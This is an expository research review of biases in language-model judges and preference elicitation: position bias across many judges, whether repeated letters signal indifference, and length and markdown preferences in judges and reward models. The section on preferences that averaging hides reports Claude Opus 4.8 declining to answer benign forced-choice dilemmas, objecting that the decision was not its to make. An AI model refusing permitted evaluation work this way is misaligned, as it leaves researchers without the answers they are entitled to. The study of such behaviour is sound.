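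Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, win-rate gaps ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.125. Newer and larger models usually had smaller gaps, though GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did not. The team had predicted that these two and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all designed to reason before answering, would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because the researchers had switched the reasoning off or kept it very short, these results are little evidence of how reasoning would affect the gap.

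The largest gaps may not measure position alone. When a judge must choose one of two answers, each pair on which it picks the same answer in both orders adds one win for each position. The gap is then half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever answer comes first and the share on which it picks whichever comes second, so it cannot exceed half the flip rate. (In the example above, 0.15 is half of 30%.) Nine of the 17 judges for which Norman and colleagues give both figures exceed this limit. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, has a gap of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, are a possible reason. If ties count among the verdicts, a judge that declares many of them picks the first answer in fewer than half of its verdicts even when it has no position bias.

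The flip rates, which are easier to interpret, averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, and the rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%. These two also picked the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. As in multiple-choice tests, order seems to matter most when the comparison is hard for the judge, and the same benchmark may be hard for one judge and easy for another.

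Two other judges, GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, resemble the balanced one in the example. Their win-rate gaps on MT-Bench were only 0.013 and 0.020, but they flipped on 13.7% and 18.1% of pairs. They were also the least consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated the same prompts, so chance probably produced some of those flips. The researchers do not subtract chance flips from these rates.

### Judges of 2024 and 2026 on the same pairs

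Lukassen and colleagues do subtract it. They reran tests from CALM, a benchmark that alters one feature of a comparison at a time and checks whether the verdict changes. Its position test uses 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with one answer that the source dataset marks as preferred and one it marks as rejected. The preferred answer always comes first in CALM's own data, so a judge that favoured the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the preferred answer first in only half the items.

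They tested seven ordinary language models, two from CALM's original line-up (GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and write no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. For example, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef both derive from Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the seven ordinary judges.

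Results are in percent or percentage points, with the 95% interval for the excess in brackets. The last column shows how many points an answer gained from being in the position the judge favoured, first for preferred answers and then for rejected ones. If all of a judge's verdicts that changed after a swap favoured the same position, this gain would be about as large as the share of verdicts that changed.

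| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on repetition | Excess | Lean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4.1 | 37 [32, 42] | first, 42 and 36 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26 | 4.6 | 21 [17, 25] | first, 22 and 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1.8 | 3 [1, 5] | 2 or less |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 3.6 | 3 [1, 6] | 1 or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3.0 | 1 [−1, 3] | 2 or less |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 8.9 | 6 [2, 10] | first, 6 and 8 |
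| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9.3 | 6 [2, 9] | 2 or less |
| *Typed decision models* | | | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 10 | 1.8 | 8 [6, 11] | second, 5 and 6 |
| Kev 4B | 19 | 0.0 | 19 [15, 23] | second, 7 and 16 |
| Tev1 4B | 24 | 0.0 | 24 [20, 29] | second, 19 and 17 |
| Solar Decide | 24 | 9.5 | 15 [11, 20] | first, 14 and 17 |
| D1 | 13 | 0.2 | 12 [9, 16] | first, 8 and 11 |
| Perplexity Decider | 8 | 0.0 | 8 [5, 10] | none |
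| Clef | 14 | 0.0 | 14 [11, 17] | second, 7 and 9 |
| Clef Flash | 19 | 0.0 | 19 [16, 23] | second, 14 and 12 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o still behave as the early reports described, and nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's flips favour the answer shown first. Lukassen and colleagues count a model as biased only when the whole interval for the excess lies above 5 points. All eight decision models meet that standard, but none of the five ordinary judges from 2026 does. They conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from language-model judges of 2026.

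That conclusion may be too broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B still change 15% of their verdicts when the two answers are swapped, and their intervals allow for an excess of 9 or 10 points. In the multilingual *PRIMEAPE* test, graders changed an even larger share of their verdicts on average, though that figure includes changes by chance. It seems safer to say that several leading models have little position bias when they compare English answers to ordinary questions.

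Swapping the two answers changes 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of those of its parent model, Qwen3.8-27B, a difference that chance could easily produce. Clef's excess of swap changes over repetition changes is more than twice Qwen's only because, as the repetition column shows, Clef never changes a verdict when the same comparison is repeated, while Qwen often does. The study's results cannot show whether position bias in the decision models comes from the retraining, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the software reads the verdict.

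The way the software handles ties can also favor the first answer. When Tev1, D1 or Solar Decide gives both answers exactly the same probability, the reply always names A. Lukassen and colleagues exclude these ties because counting them would make a default setting look like a preference for the first answer.

### Which place a judge favours

*BayesJudge*, which found different leans in different models, estimates them with an equation that separates the pull of a place from the pull of the content. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that X wins divided by the probability that Y wins. Let θ stand for how strongly the judge prefers X's content and β for how strongly it is drawn to first place. Then:

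log-odds for X when X is first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds for X when Y is first = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines removes β, and subtracting them removes θ, so a quarter of the difference is β. A tester who uses only one order sees the two quantities only as a sum and can't tell a preference for X from a preference for first place. In practice the judges returned only letters, so *BayesJudge* estimated β from many swapped pairs.

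On a set of news summaries, β was about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value means a lean towards the summary shown second. When two summaries are equally good, θ is zero and the odds of the second beating the first are e^(−2β). These odds are about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose β is compatible with no lean. The raw counts show the same lean for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its verdict changed with the order in 908 comparisons, excluding tie-tie matches, and it picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one.

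In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same equation, with one constant for each judge. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with the answers shown in both orders. Both models treat position bias as a fixed amount that does not depend on the answers, much as PriDe does with letters. This fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose flips nearly all go one way, but fits Perplexity Decider poorly. Its constant would be near zero even though swapping the answers changes 8% of its verdicts, because those changes go in directions that cancel out.

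A model's position bias on one task may also be a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an extreme preference for the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but Norman and colleagues found a win-rate gap of only 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3% when the same model judged MT-Bench answers. The difference may be due to the task or to the form of the request, since *BayesJudge* asked for a single letter and Norman and colleagues also collected written reasoning.

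GPT-4o-mini favours the second position in *BayesJudge*, which compared the two orders directly. The model picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever came first on 27. *The Coin Flip Judge?* appears to show the opposite, reporting that answer A, described as the one shown first, won most trials on 21 of 29 questions. This is weaker evidence of position bias because the study randomised the order of the answers across trials, and GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A while GPT-4o had written every answer B. The result could therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing, as the paper partly acknowledges.

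*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether the direction of position bias is stable. Its judges read one text and chose a score from a list of five described options. The researchers rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. Each model's bias had the same direction on all four datasets. Gemma-3-12B, which had a weaker bias, favoured the last position on three datasets and the first on the fourth. This pattern suggests that strong biases keep their direction more consistently than weak ones, although these judges were choosing scores rather than comparing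 answers.

### What a robust judge is robust to

A judge can give very stable verdicts on repeated runs and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of any judge, at 0.992 where 1 is perfect, and also the largest win-rate gap. They call this the consistency–bias paradox. Both can occur together because a judge that always answered A would have perfect self-agreement regardless of what the answers said.

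The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Lukassen and colleagues compared the typical decision model with the typical ordinary judge from 2026 on 11 tests of irrelevant changes, including position. The decision model looked more robust in eight tests when they measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same, but in only three after they subtracted changes that occurred by chance.

Swapping the order of two answers may change a model's probabilities without changing its verdict. Because decision models return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues could look for shifts too small to change the winner. In the position test and three others, the typical decision model kept its verdict while its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Repeating a prompt moved the probability by about 0.003. Anyone who uses these probabilities as scores, for example to train another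 model, would pass on an effect that counting changed verdicts does not show.

The layout of the request matters less. Lukassen and colleagues also gave the decision models the same material in two other layouts, one that put each answer in its own field and one that asked about six criteria separately. No model clearly switched to favouring the opposite position, although Solar Decide's average lean towards the first answer disappeared in one of the layouts. This makes it less likely that the leans are caused by one particular prompt.

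Whether swapping two answers flips a verdict depends on the pair of answers as well as the judge. When a swap flipped one decision model's verdict, it flipped another's on the same pair 32% of the time, compared with 14% when the first model's verdict held. A flip is therefore partly a sign that many judges find the two answers close.

A strongly biased judge tends to stay biased in the same direction when a tester repeats the prompt, changes the layout or, in the tests by Xu and colleagues, changes the dataset. The evidence does not support the broader claims that language models in general prefer the first answer or that one model has the same bias on every task. An accurate description of a bias therefore has to include its conditions, such as "favours the second of two summaries when asked for a single letter". Someone who valued second position for its own sake would have no obvious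 reason to care about it when comparing summaries but hardly at all when comparing chat answers.

### Telling a judge to ignore the order

Testers commonly tell judges to ignore the order of the answers. The MT-Bench prompt included this instruction in the etiquette case, and Lukassen and colleagues gave CALM's version of it to all 15 of their judges. Every result in the table above, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's excess of 37 points, therefore came from a judge that had been told to ignore order.

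Lukassen and colleagues did not run the test without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helps. It may partly explain why the newer judges do so well, or they might do equally well without any mention of order. The *BayesJudge* prompt asks for impartiality but does not mention order, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily toward one position with that prompt, whereas Claude Haiku 5.5 had no clear lean with CALM's instruction. But those results come from different models, tasks and output formats. A proper test would give one judge the same pairs in both orders, with and without the instruction, and compare the excess.

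There is also reason to expect limited success. A judge sees only one order, so it cannot check whether the other would have changed its verdict. Other irrelevant influences are easier to resist because, unlike order, they are stated in the prompt, where the judge can consider and reject them. In one of CALM's tests, the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer a particular answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied in one such case that popularity does not measure accuracy, and chose the other answer.

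When a judge model has been told to ignore answer order, any remaining position bias conflicts with that instruction, which counts against it more than a mere lack of support would. This is some evidence against treating the bias as a value, but it is not decisive, because the instruction comes from the prompt. A competition judge who breaks the rules by favoring her home town may still value loyalty to it. Her loyalty would also show in other ways, such as pride when the town wins or an argument that the rule is unfair, while a bias that appears only in verdicts offers no comparable evidence.

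Since the instruction does not reliably remove the bias, Lukassen and colleagues recommend changing the procedure. A tester can ask a decision model about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities for each answer, so that both answers benefit equally from the position the model favours. This doubles the number of queries. It changed the accuracy of the eight decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, as one would expect if the bias does not help them assess content.

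## Choices between options a model rates as equal

Order may matter most between close options because a model with no preference still has to answer A or B. Always giving the same letter may express indifference when the question offers no other way to do so.

### A car or $3,000

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed this reading in *Utility Engineering*, while testing whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each. They then fitted a utility model to the combined answers, scoring each outcome so that higher-scoring outcomes are chosen more often.

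When a model had no clear favourite, it often chose the same letter after the options were swapped. In a sample of such pairs, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Offered $10,000 or a car, GPT-4o took the money in both orders, and offered $1,000 or a car, it took the car in both. At $3,000, where one would expect the money and the car to be worth about the same, it answered A in both orders, so its choice followed the letter.

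If a model answers "A" in both orders, averaging over the orders counts its choice as an even split between the two options. Across many language models, utility models that used these averages predicted held-out choices markedly better than those that did not. Mazeika and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models have learned to convey indifference by repeating a letter.

### A constant push

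A simple choice model can produce the same results without any signal of indifference:

P(first option) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(k × d + a))

Here d is the utility of the first option minus that of the second, k is how strongly choices respond to that difference, and a is a position term, which is positive when the model is biased towards the first option. *BayesJudge* uses the same logistic function, including the fixed position term, in different notation.

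Suppose the push toward the first option, a, is 1. In a tie d is zero, so whichever option comes first wins 73% of the time. Now suppose one option is better by a scaled difference (k times the utility difference) of 4. If it comes first, the sum is 4 + 1 = 5 and it wins about 99% of the time. If it comes second, the sum for the first option is −4 + 1 = −3, so the better option still wins about 95% of the time. The same push moves the tied choice by 23 percentage points but the clear one by only a few.

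If a model always gives its more probable answer, position decides the choice whenever the scaled difference is smaller than position's push. GPT-4o's answers about the car fit this pattern. The difference would be smaller than the push at $3,000 and larger at $1,000 and $10,000.

A constant push also explains the improved fit. In the tied example, averaging 73% and 27% gives 50%. In the example with a clear preference, the better option averages 97.3%, close to the 98.2% it would get without any push. The utility models have no term for position, so they fit worse when the data lean consistently toward one position. Averaging over both orders removes most of that lean, whatever its cause. Mazeika and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that these language models have preferences about content in addition to the order effect, but it doesn't establish what choosing the same letter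 in both orders means.

A model can also split its choices evenly between two options without rating them as equal. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted statistical models in which each answer draws on one of several rankings, with some chance of a random pick. Seven open-weight language models produced preference cycles, such as favouring X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed. Order effects therefore don't account for all the inconsistency, and two opposed rankings could average out to an even split.

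### Identical options

The two readings make different predictions about exact ties. If the push is constant, it should be no stronger when the options are identical than when they differ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports data on this from 12 models asked to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven open-weight models, the researchers could read the probabilities of A and B directly.

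These seven models never picked the same position in both orders across 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They did so in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility according to the fitted model. Both readings predict this rise.

The researchers also gave the models pairs in which A and B described the same portfolio. The table compares those results with what a constant position effect would produce. The third column shows the predicted values, found by applying the formula above to each model's average position term. The last column shows the observed values, calculated from the study's measure of how evenly each model divided its probability between the two letters.

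| Model | Position term | Favoured letter's expected share in a tie | Its actual share for identical portfolios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 54% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 67% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 64% | 87% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 59% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 58% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.38 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | 64% | over 99.9% |

The first two models behave roughly as a constant push predicts. The others favour one letter much more strongly when the options are identical, as expected if the letter had a special role in ties. This is better evidence for the indifference reading than the improved fit, but it has two weaknesses. A prompt with two word-for-word identical options is odd and might trigger habits specific to such prompts. The push also varies among ordinary pairs. Qwen3-8B's position term went from 0.3 to about −1.0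 when the researchers used a different sample of portfolios. A push that varies this way could be large for identical options even if the letter had no special role in ties.

Another test is to improve one option slightly. Someone exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car. Under a constant push toward A, the extra money would have to be worth enough to outweigh the push. Mazeika and colleagues give GPT-4o's answers for only three sums, so the range over which it repeats A could be narrow or wide. If it repeated A at both $2,500 and $5,000, exact indifference could not explain this, because both sums would have to be worth the same as the car, and therefore the same as each other. A vaguer lack of preference could still explain it, just as people who cannot rank two careers often still cannot after a small rise in one of the salaries.

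### Offering a neutral answer

A more direct test is to give the model a "no preference" option. If the model repeats a letter in place of a neutral answer, the repetition should then disappear, and any remaining choices of A or B should follow the content. A constant bias toward one letter would still affect close comparisons in which the model chose A or B.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should have priority when they conflict. The models could also answer that both deserve equal weight or that "it depends". Models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. The researchers also used 3,000 detailed moral dilemmas, on which models differed widely. Versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral almost every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked a side.

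Removing the neutral answers made the models' stated priorities better predictors of their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained for a stable ranking.

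These results support one premise of the indifference reading, that many forced choices have no firm preference behind them. They don't show that repeated letters come from those same comparisons, because Mahajan and colleagues did not run a swap test. Answering "it depends" also differs from being indifferent, since someone can have a strong view about privacy in each particular case without having one about privacy in general. The neutral answers were always C and D, so a bias towards later options could have raised their share. The position of a neutral option can affect how often a model picks it. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, the model abstained on 92.6% of items when the "unknown" option came first and on about 95% when it came second or third.

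Models can fall back on a default answer when they have no way to express uncertainty. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) included questions about whether an item was among someone's top choices when a tie at the cut-off made this impossible to settle. Without an "uncertain" option, almost all the answers that had been "uncertain" became "yes" instead of dividing evenly between "yes" and "no". A reader who saw only the forced answers would mistake this default for a real judgement that the item was among the top choices.

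Results from simulated users give less support to the idea of a learned signal. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user had no colour preference and asked whether the user would take a tangerine or a pewter phone case. The answers shifted when the researchers changed only the user's attitude to risk. This is inconsistent with neutrality, which would allow a model to always answer tangerine but not to shift its answers because of an irrelevant fact. Across five models and two kinds of preference, colour and sound, such shifts exceeded the researchers' threshold in 38% to 76% of test cases, compared with at most 3.6% when the prompt gave the user a definite preference.

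The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, so they had not missed the statement. Adding an answer for indifference either left the shifts large or, in one model, also weakened the effect of risk attitude on questions about risk. Ren and colleagues also told two models to break ties by taking the first option, but 30% to 90% of the questions remained sensitive, so the models did not follow this rule reliably. The experiments concern a described user's preferences, which may work differently from a model's own, but they suggest that many weak influences can decide a close choice and that position may be one of them.

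### Preferences that averaging hides

A model may repeat a letter under some conditions and choose by content under others. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, presenting the options in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8, run through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. On one of them it answered B all 20 times in each order, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time. A method that treats repeated letters as indifference would record this as a perfect tie.

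The share of dilemmas with a repeated letter fell to 39% when Won and colleagues used Anthropic's API directly, and to 22% when they also enabled reasoning. They scored how one-sided the choices were, from 0 (always evenly split) to 1 (always the same side). Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the first change and was 0.64 after the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from repeating a letter on every dilemma to repeating one on 22% of them, and its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

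At least under the later conditions, both models clearly leaned one way on many dilemmas that averaging had recorded as neutral. Won and colleagues do not treat the later answers as the models' true values. Most of the change in Opus's score came from switching programs, with reasoning off both times, so its results fit poorly with the explanation that the models were indifferent at first and formed a preference only when they had room to think.

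Opus also declined to choose on about 10% of attempts through the programming interface, objecting that a one-letter answer would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. In a separate comparison, it refused 85 of 720 times without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) and never with one written for an AI agent. A forced answer can therefore hide an objection to the question as well as a lack of preference.

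### Reasoning without a correct answer

Step-by-step reasoning increased order effects for four small models in the portfolio study, where the questions had no right answer. On factual questions, it usually reduces them. Llama 3.1 8B's position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which would raise the first option's share in a tie from 54% to 93%. The term rose from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3-8B's term reversed direction, going from 0.31 to −1.14.

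Part of this could be a general sharpening of the answers, since reasoning also made all four models respond more strongly to the portfolios. But the position term grew faster in size than that response did. For Llama 3.1 8B, it grew about fifteenfold, while k grew about fivefold. The indifference reading does not easily explain this. The models were distinguishing the portfolios more sharply, so they should have had fewer ties to signal, and position should have mattered less relative to content. The study suggests that the written reasoning may add its own order effect or rationalise the existing one.

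Won and colleagues found the opposite trend in larger models given value dilemmas, so the lack of a correct answer does not by itself determine the effect of reasoning.

### Picking and choosing

A model that repeatedly gives the same letter may nevertheless be indifferent between the options in some cases, which raises the question of whether a habit of breaking ties is itself a preference. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting an option. A person chooses when differences in her preferences determine what she takes. She picks when she is indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking, because she has a reason to take a can but no reason to take that one instead of the one next to it.

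When a shopper picks one of several identical cans, something still causes her to take that one. She may take the nearest can every week, and an observer could predict this as reliably as if she preferred it. But she would have no reason to object if the shop assistant handed her the next can instead. If she did object, or paid a little extra for the nearest can, that would suggest she had cared about position all along.

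The same distinction applies to a model that answers A, the first option, because it rates both options as equal. That judgment supports giving either answer, but it gives no reason to prefer the first one. The indifference reading makes position bias somewhat less isolated, because it connects the behaviour to a judgment about the options.

A model could also have a real preference for the option listed first that matters only when everything else is equal, as a traveller might care about a window seat only if the fares are the same. Forced choices between tied options cannot distinguish this from picking without a preference. Offering a coin toss might help, because only a model with this preference would have a reason to refuse it.

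Some position preferences are too strong to be tie-breaking. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user, then fitted a statistical model of the choices with a constant for position. Dividing that constant by the fitted effect of price gives the monetary value of being listed first, which was about HK$100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B, where rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. Several smaller models consistently chose the first room whatever it offered.

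Indifference could explain Llama's lean only if the model rated two otherwise identical rooms as equal when one cost HK$960 more, but its other choices show that it responds to price. Indifference also doesn't readily explain order effects that make a model less accurate on hard comparisons, where one answer is better. In such cases position outweighs differences that matter to the task, so the model is not choosing between equals. One would expect a person who paid HK$960 more for a room because it was first on the list to have some view about why first place was worth the money.

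## Preference for long and formatted answers

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. Format bias is a preference for headings, lists, bold type and similar features beyond what they add to the answer. Both are harder to measure than position bias because swapping two answers leaves their content intact, while added length or formatting can improve an answer. A hundred extra words may include a useful example, and a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow, so a judge that prefers the longer or more structured version may be right.

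### Changing length without changing quality

To test whether a judge prefers length itself, a tester can have a language model lengthen an answer without adding information, then check whether the judge prefers the longer version. Keeping new information out is difficult. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample answer on the benefits of exercise, which lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The lengthened version also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer it for those additions.

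Rewriting can also change an answer's wording or tone. To allow for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen each answer and then shorten the result. They compared the long version with the re-shortened one instead of the original, so GPT-4o had rewritten both texts.

The opposite test, truncation, cuts a complete answer so that the shorter version lacks something. The judge should prefer the longer version, and doing so is not evidence of bias, because a judge that favors length and a judge that favors completeness will both choose it. The test is mainly useful for checking that a judge that doesn't favor padding still detects missing content.

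To check for format bias, a tester can show the judge the same text with and without markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks and hash signs to mark bold type, headings and lists. A human baseline helps when testing for both length and format bias. If people compare the same pairs and like the formatted version as much as the judge does, the judge's preference may only reflect what readers find useful.

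### Five judges and their human baseline

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used all these designs to test five models. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are from an older generation. Fifty pairs tested padding, with answers that averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer of about 485 words with a version cut to about 182. A further 50 pairs compared markdown with plain prose, and the judges saw these pairs in both orders.

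Soumik scores the preference for padding or formatting as the share of verdicts in its favour minus the share against it. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version, and 0 means it favoured neither overall. If there are no ties, +0.40 is a 70% to 30% split. The last column of the table gives a different measure, taken from Norman and colleagues, whose 21 judges included all five of these models.

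| Judge | Padding score | Padding score, reasoning first | Chose complete over truncated | Markdown score | Length correlation in the 21-judge study |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
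| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version. The evidence for Claude's preference is weak, though. Its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The score also turned slightly positive when Soumik asked Claude to reason step by step before its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40 means 20 more verdicts for the longer answer, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

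Preferences for markdown were stronger. To check whether this was because markdown is easier to read, Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it between 73% (Llama) and 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

Llama's 73% understates its preference for formatting, because it rated about seven of the 30 pairs as ties and chose plain prose in only one, while the two people never chose a tie. The human figure is also uncertain, because it comes from two people, one of them the study's author, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer in nearly every pair, far more often than either person did.

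Bharadwaj and colleagues have a larger human baseline, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair. They tested reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. The reward models scored the lengthened answer higher 60.1% of the time, while the human majority preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

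The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether a strong preference for formatting exceeds what readers want. They used different texts and different kinds of model, so both results could be correct for the material each study used. The evidence that models favor padding more than people do is stronger, at least for these reward models. This preference can reverse in newer systems. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, language-model judges from 2026 chose it 10 to 19 percentage points less often. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant verbosity bias in models that judge recorded speech.

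### Why length correlations can be near zero

Norman and colleagues measured how the difference in length between two answers correlated with the judge's verdict on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They conclude that length is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023. They caution that they used only one judging prompt, and they do not claim that the bias is gone.

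The two studies measure different things. A padding test keeps content as constant as possible, so a slight preference for length may decide the verdict. In ordinary pairs, one answer is often clearly better, and that difference in quality decides the verdict despite any preference for length. A judge could therefore favour padding in Soumik's test even if length rarely affects its ordinary verdicts.

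This explains only part of the difference. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 80 of 100 ordinary pairs, with the longer answer better in half of them, and picks the longer answer in the other 20 because they are close in quality. The longer answer then wins 40 + 20 = 60 times, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between being longer and winning. A correlation of 0.01 would mean that the longer answer won only about 50.5 times in 100. If the judge consistently preferred longer answers in close pairs, the correlation would be that low only if close pairs were very rare.

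The judge may also reward the detail in some long answers and penalise the filler in others, so that the two effects cancel out. The calculation could also hide a real correlation. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the length difference changes sign when the answers swap places. Unless the coding of the verdict changes too, results from the two orders cancel.

A correlation this close to zero would be surprising even in an unbiased judge. Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that judged only on quality would probably choose them somewhat more often. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports this pattern for clinical answers, where the winners of pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers. This finding is also a correlation, so it does not by itself show that length caused the wins. A controlled pair gives better evidence than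 either correlation about whether a judge prefers length itself.

### From raters' choices to models' preferences

According to Lukassen and colleagues, Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that language-model judges favoured longer answers more than people did. AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots using a language model's verdicts, added a length-controlled version in 2024. This version fits a statistical model to the verdicts to estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

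The usual explanation for the bias begins with the people who rate answers. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater chose, and train a reward model to score the chosen responses higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the standard formula, the logistic function already used for choices between options, here applied to two scores, r₁ and r₂:

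P(rater chooses answer 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If raters tend to choose answers with a certain feature, the reward model can predict their choices better by giving that feature extra points. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at pairs in which only one answer used a list or similar structure. Raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that scored answers only on structure would fit these choices best with a bonus of ln(0.655 ÷ 0.345), or about 0.64 points.

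Picking winners by reward model score can turn a moderate preference in the labels into a nearly uniform one. If two answers are otherwise equal, the 0.64-point bonus makes the structured one win every time, although raters chose structured answers only about two times in three.

Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well, and its answers take on the features that raise scores. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that answers grew longer during such training and that length accounted for much of the measured improvement. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers, cites their work.

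Some widely used datasets, including UltraFeedback, take their preference labels from models of roughly GPT-4's class rather than from human raters. One model's bias can therefore pass into another's training even if no person shares it.

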